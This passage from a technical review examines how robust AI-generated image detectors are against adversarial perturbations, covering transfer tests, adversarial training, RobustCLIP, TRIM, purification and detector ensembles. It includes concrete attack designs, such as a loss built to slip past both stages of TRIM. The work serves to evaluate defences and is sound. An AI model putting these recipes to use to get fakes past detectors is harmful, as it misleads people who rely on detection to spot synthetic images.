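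A pass is much weaker evidence, which is why Eddoubi and colleagues call RAID a "necessary, not sufficient" test. In their tables, each of the seven single-surrogate attacks at 16/255 left at least one target with a relative AUROC drop of 7.5% or less. But all seven detectors fell to an AUROC of 0.05 or less when the attack used their own gradients. Whichever surrogate a tester had chosen, at least one very fragile detector would have passed.

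Passing the test is more informative when the pool of surrogates is larger, especially if it includes detectors closely related to the target. If the target measures reconstruction error, at least one surrogate should too. Demchenko and colleagues found that even an attack on a different autoencoder usually worked. But no fixed pool covers an attacker who builds a surrogate specifically for the attack. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* includes such an attacker in its threat model, one who can't query the target but knows the common designs and can train new surrogates.

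A fixed set also loses value once developers use it. A detector trained on RAID's images could learn to recognise the noise that these attacks leave, and pass the test without becoming any harder to fool with a new attack. The tester should ask what data the detector was trained on and compute some new attacks, with surrogates and settings that the developer hasn't seen.

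## Testing detectors that have been hardened

In adversarial training, the most widely used defence for ordinary image classifiers, a developer generates new attacks throughout training instead of using a fixed set of attacked images. Published results for AI-generated image detectors trained this way range from complete failure to nearly perfect accuracy under attack. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in how the researchers ran their attacks.

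### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, the developer runs a few PGD steps on a batch of training images, updates the weights on the attacked images, and then attacks the updated network on the next batch. This takes a lot of computation: *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-50 detector took about 3.3 hours to train normally and 15 hours to train adversarially. TRADES, a common variant, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack.

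Diao and colleagues tried both methods on Wang's design and UnivFD, using ProGAN images and GenImage, a large collection of photographs and generated pictures:

| Detector and training images | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's design, ProGAN | PGD training | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| Wang's design, ProGAN | TRADES | 50.1% | 6.5% |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | PGD training | 69.6% | 0% |
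| UnivFD, ProGAN | TRADES | 95.5% | 0% |
| Wang's design, GenImage | PGD training | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Wang's design, GenImage | TRADES | 55.2% | 9.4% |
| UnivFD, GenImage | PGD training | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| UnivFD, GenImage | TRADES | 56.8% | 0% |

The 49.9% accuracy under attack in the first row is no better than guessing on a balanced set, even though it is much higher than 0%. A relative measure would make this detector look excellent, because it kept 99% of its clean accuracy. UnivFD with TRADES failed in a different way. It still worked on clean ProGAN images but had no protection against the attack.

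In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the loss in PGD training hovered around 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a detector that gives every image a score of 0.5. Reducing the training budget to 1/255 didn't help, and clean accuracy stayed at about 51%. The two papers share authors and many figures, so this isn't independent confirmation.

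Diao and colleagues suspect that detectors come to rely on faint generator artefacts early in training, and that these artefacts collapse as soon as the training images are attacked. Zhang and colleagues explain the failure using mutual information, a measure of how much information the network's features carry about the label. It stayed near zero when they trained a detector adversarially, but not in a network that learned to tell dogs from cats, which suggests that having only two classes isn't the problem. However, they estimated mutual information as a constant minus the cross-entropy loss, so a value near zero mostly just means that the loss never fell.

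### A better result on faces

Adversarial training doesn't always collapse. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 detector on three sets of face photographs and two sets of generated faces. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 99.0% on CelebA, one of the photograph sets, and to between 70.8% and nearly 100% on the others. They suggest that faces are easier because facial patterns are relatively fixed. A small perturbation budget could also explain the result, but they don't state the budget.

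The detector did much worse on unfamiliar faces. The next table shows its results after training on only LFW photographs and SFHQ fakes. Each test set contains only one class, so the rows have to be read together.

| Test set | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (real) | 100.0% | 92.7% | 64.1% |
| CelebA (real) | 94.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
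| Selfie (real) | 41.4% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| SFHQ (fake) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| SDFace (fake) | 86.9% | 99.4% | 64.5% |

Sun and colleagues cite results on SDFace, a dataset the detector had never seen, where adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 64.5%. But the trained detector also labels 98% of unaltered CelebA photographs as AI-generated. A detector so biased towards "AI-generated" will do well on almost any set of fakes.

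They also combined adversarial training with DIRE, and some of those results can't be worst cases. On one collection of non-face images, accuracy was 57.0% without an attack and 99.4% under attack. The attacker could have done better by leaving the images unaltered, which any perturbation budget allows. In their published training algorithm, the PGD gradient doesn't pass through DIRE's reconstruction, and the test attack may have had the same fault. Their undefended DIRE kept between 39% and nearly 100% accuracy on faces under attack, whereas in *Fragile Reconstruction* an attack that included the reconstruction reduced DIRE's accuracy to almost zero.

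### Starting from hardened features

A developer can also harden a detector by replacing the network that supplies its features, without changing how the detector is trained. RobustCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to give attacked images nearly the same features as the originals. Mavali and colleagues replaced the ordinary CLIP in UnivFD with RobustCLIP, kept it frozen, and trained only the final linear layer.

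If φ(x) stands for the image's features and w for the weights of the final layer, an attack can change the logit z by at most

|z(x + δ) − z(x)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂

An image with a logit of 3 therefore keeps its verdict as long as the right-hand side stays below 3. RobustCLIP is trained to keep the feature change small, but a network trained to ignore small changes may also ignore some of the faint traces that generators leave.

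Mavali and colleagues tested two versions, with encoders trained at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. All the attacks used a budget of 8/255, and the figures are AUROCs:

| Attack | Ordinary UnivFD | RobustCLIP, 2/255 | RobustCLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.723 | 0.765 |
| Several surrogates | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| Several surrogates, random transformations | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
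| One fixed pattern for all images | 0.286 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| Queries to the target | 0.662 | 0.765 | 0.782 |

These figures come from the paper's table of defence results. For the attack with random transformations, which the paper calls Diverse Input, the table gives 0.605 and 0.722, but the paper's text gives 0.689 and 0.757.

The improvement over ordinary UnivFD is large whichever figures are right, but the hardened detectors would still miss most attacked fakes in practice. At a 5% false-positive rate, they caught 62.4% and 54.4% of fakes before the attack, 31.1% and 33.3% under PGD, and 16.9% and 29.7% under the attack with random transformations.

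### Why the results disagree

Differences in training could explain part of the gap. Diao and colleagues trained detectors to separate attacked real images from attacked fakes, and that training failed. Mavali and colleagues used an encoder hardened for general use, so they did not have to train against attacks themselves. If Diao and colleagues kept CLIP frozen, as in the original UnivFD, their training could adjust only w. Attacks would still have moved the features as far as before, which fits the 95.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

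But a test of the same defence suggests that the results differ mainly because the attacks did. Zhang and colleagues also put RobustCLIP into UnivFD and ran white-box attacks at 8/255. On ProGAN images, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 3.4% under PGD and about 2% under AutoAttack. On GenImage, it fell from 79.8% to about 11% under PGD and about 8% under AutoAttack.

The choice of metric can't explain this. A fake can outscore a real image only if the detector classifies at least one of the two correctly. At 3.4% accuracy on a balanced set, the shares of real images and fakes it classifies correctly add up to less than 7%, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.07. Mavali and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.723 and 0.765 under PGD.

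The paper doesn't specify whether the PGD gradients came from the hardened detector or from another one. The results give some reason to doubt that they came from the hardened detector, because the attack with random transformations was stronger than PGD on both hardened versions, and in the paper's main tests that attack never used the target's gradients. If PGD did use the hardened detector's gradients, a transfer attack shouldn't have beaten it, and the tester should suspect gradient masking or poor settings. If it didn't, the PGD result is little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who has the weights.

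The rest of the attack is also not thorough enough to support a claim of robustness. Mavali and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 and report no other step size and no restarts. They checked the effect of the number of iterations only on undefended detectors. Their results support the narrower claim that RobustCLIP helped against the attacks they ran. They call their test a preliminary showcase, which seems fair.

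Zhang and colleagues' figures also need caution. The two RobustCLIP versions have identical clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD on ProGAN images. This is odd for different networks and may mean that the researchers loaded the same weights twice. The researchers were also promoting a rival defence. Even so, an attack that succeeds within the budget is evidence of a vulnerability, regardless of how the tester chose its settings.

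Neither group tested the detectors at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets RobustCLIP was trained for. A white-box sweep at those budgets would be a fairer test of the defence and might reveal some real robustness.

A transfer test should also include a surrogate built on RobustCLIP itself, since attackers can often obtain a public encoder. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) shows how much knowing the encoder can help an attacker, although its results are for ordinary encoders. White-box PGD cut the AUROC of a CLIP-based detector from 0.88 to 0.00. A gray-box version, which used the same encoder and training data but not the detector's own final layers, cut it to 0.23.

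### Rebuilding the attack around the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr and colleagues, describes adaptive attacks that got around 13 published defences, even though the developers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks of their own. The tester first works out which parts of the defence must work for it to succeed, then writes a loss function that the attack optimises to make those parts fail.

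The tester has to retune the attack on the hardened detector instead of reusing settings tuned on the undefended one. Step sizes of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 may all reduce the undefended detector's accuracy to zero, so the tester can't tell which is best. The same three settings could give very different results on the hardened detector.

How robust a hardened detector appears also depends on the attack used to test it. Diao and colleagues tried to harden a Swin detector by blurring and compressing training images with 50% probability instead of 10%. PGD's success rate fell from 99.3% to 87.3%, but that of their own attack fell only from 100% to 99.2%.

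TRIM, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, shows why the loss may need to change too. It requires no training and works in two stages. The first calculates the entropy of the detector's score f, which is highest when the detector is undecided:

H = −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f)

White-box attacks often make a detector give the wrong answer with extremely high confidence, while black-box attacks often leave its output split almost evenly between real and generated. TRIM therefore reverses the verdict if the entropy of the detector's output is unusually low or high. Otherwise it blurs, crops and flips the image, runs the detector again, and reverses the original verdict if the two outputs differ too much.

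On Wang's design, TRIM's accuracy on ProGAN images was 98.9% without an attack, 100% under PGD and 90.7% under AutoAttack. The 100% is a warning sign, for the same reason as in the DIRE test on non-face images. The problem was even clearer when Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on ProGAN images and tested it on GenImage. TRIM correctly classified only 54.8% of unaltered images but 100% of those attacked with PGD. An attacker could submit the unaltered image, so the true robust accuracy can't be above 54.8%, although Zhang and colleagues present such results as evidence that TRIM's robustness generalises.

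Zhang and colleagues ran two attacks that they call adaptive: PGD with the budget cut to 1/255, and a Carlini–Wagner attack set to stop as soon as the verdict changed. With Wang's design on ProGAN images, TRIM kept about 92% accuracy under the first attack and 91% under the second, but with UnivFD on GenImage it kept only about 58% under either. Both attacks are meant to keep the entropy normal, but neither includes the second stage in its loss.

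A stronger test would target both stages. With the published limits for Wang's design, the first stage accepts a verdict if the logit is between about 3.9 and 38 in size, whatever its sign. The tester could therefore aim for a logit t of −10 for fakes and 10 for real images, and minimise

(z(x + δ) − t)² + average over random edits T of (z(T(x + δ)) − t)²

T stands for the blurring, cropping and flipping that TRIM applies. If both terms are small, the detector is wrong, its entropy looks normal, and its output for the edited copy matches its output for the original, so nothing triggers TRIM to reverse the verdict.

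The reversal may also be a weakness. TRIM reverses any verdict with very low entropy, including a correct one. A tester should try to increase the detector's confidence that a fake is AI-generated, because a logit above 38 would make TRIM label the image real. The paper's adaptive attacks don't include this one, and nobody else appears to have published an attack on TRIM.

### Flagging and cleaning attacked images

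Feature squeezing, an older defence, compares a detector's outputs for an image and a simplified copy, and treats disagreement as a sign of an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Wang's design at 8/255. Its accuracy on ProGAN images was 98.0% under PGD but only 0.4% under AutoAttack. On GenImage, it was 100% under PGD and 2.1% under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone could therefore have made the defence look nearly perfect.

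Ordinary processing can ruin a method for flagging attacks, even without an adaptive attacker. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* describes a classifier that used the changes in eight detectors' scores when an image was cropped in three ways. It separated fakes attacked at 2/255 from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.981.

On a competition's test set, however, the classifier's false-positive rate was 87.2% for images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, compared with 6.7% at 90 or above. Compression changed the detectors' scores in much the same way as the attack. A second method looked for unusual features inside a single detector, but compressed photographs stood out even more than attacked images. A third method measured how much one detector's logit changed after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle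 value of its neighbourhood. It reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.98 on four kinds of attacked images, but the signal collapsed at JPEG quality 70. Any test of such a method therefore needs clean images with the same compression history as the attacked ones. It also needs an attack designed to keep the signal small.

Purification is a particular problem for these detectors because the purifier is itself a generative model, so it can erase the traces that distinguish a fake or add new ones to a photograph. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ProGAN images, Wang's design with DiffPure had 54.0% accuracy under PGD, but only 53.4% on clean images. The attack made no difference because purification had already made the detector ineffective.

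*Fragile Reconstruction* sets out a protocol for testing purification on DIRE, AEROBLADE and LaRE². The protocol adds noise equivalent to 1% to 10% of the diffusion schedule, then removes the noise with the model that generated each fake. But it purifies images only after the attack is complete. Testing an attacker who knows about the purifier would also require computing the attack's gradient through the purification step.

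### Combining detectors

A developer might run many detectors and flag an image if any of them classifies it as AI-generated. An attacker must then fool every detector with the same image, which seems much harder than fooling one.

The attack in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation* suggests that combining detectors may not make evasion hard enough. It targeted 12 detectors together and altered 1,002 generated faces by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255 budget. Eight of the detectors caught at least one face each, for a total of 289 detections. Some of these may have been of the same face, so at least 713 faces, or 71%, got past all 12. This was a white-box attack on fakes only, so the result doesn't show how the combination would handle attacked photographs or an attacker with less access.

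### Testing on attacks that predate the defence

*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent gains without adversarial training. The method adds statistics about an image's frequencies, including how often extreme values occur, and removes information about what the picture shows. It raised the accuracy of D³, a recent detector, on attacked images from 81.9% to 97.15%.

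Those images came from an earlier attack that alters the image generator instead of adding noise to finished pictures. Shahjahan and colleagues excluded RAID's noise-based attacks because the noise may noticeably reduce image quality. The 97.15% figure therefore doesn't support claims about changes of up to 8/255.

The images also predate the new defence, so their maker couldn't have designed them to evade it. Shahjahan and colleagues object to adversarial training on similar grounds, because an attacker can use an adversarially trained surrogate to create new images that the defence can't handle. Their own method could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. A tester could check by adding the new frequency statistics to the surrogate and repeating the generator attack. White-box PGD could be run separately to test any claim about pixel changes.
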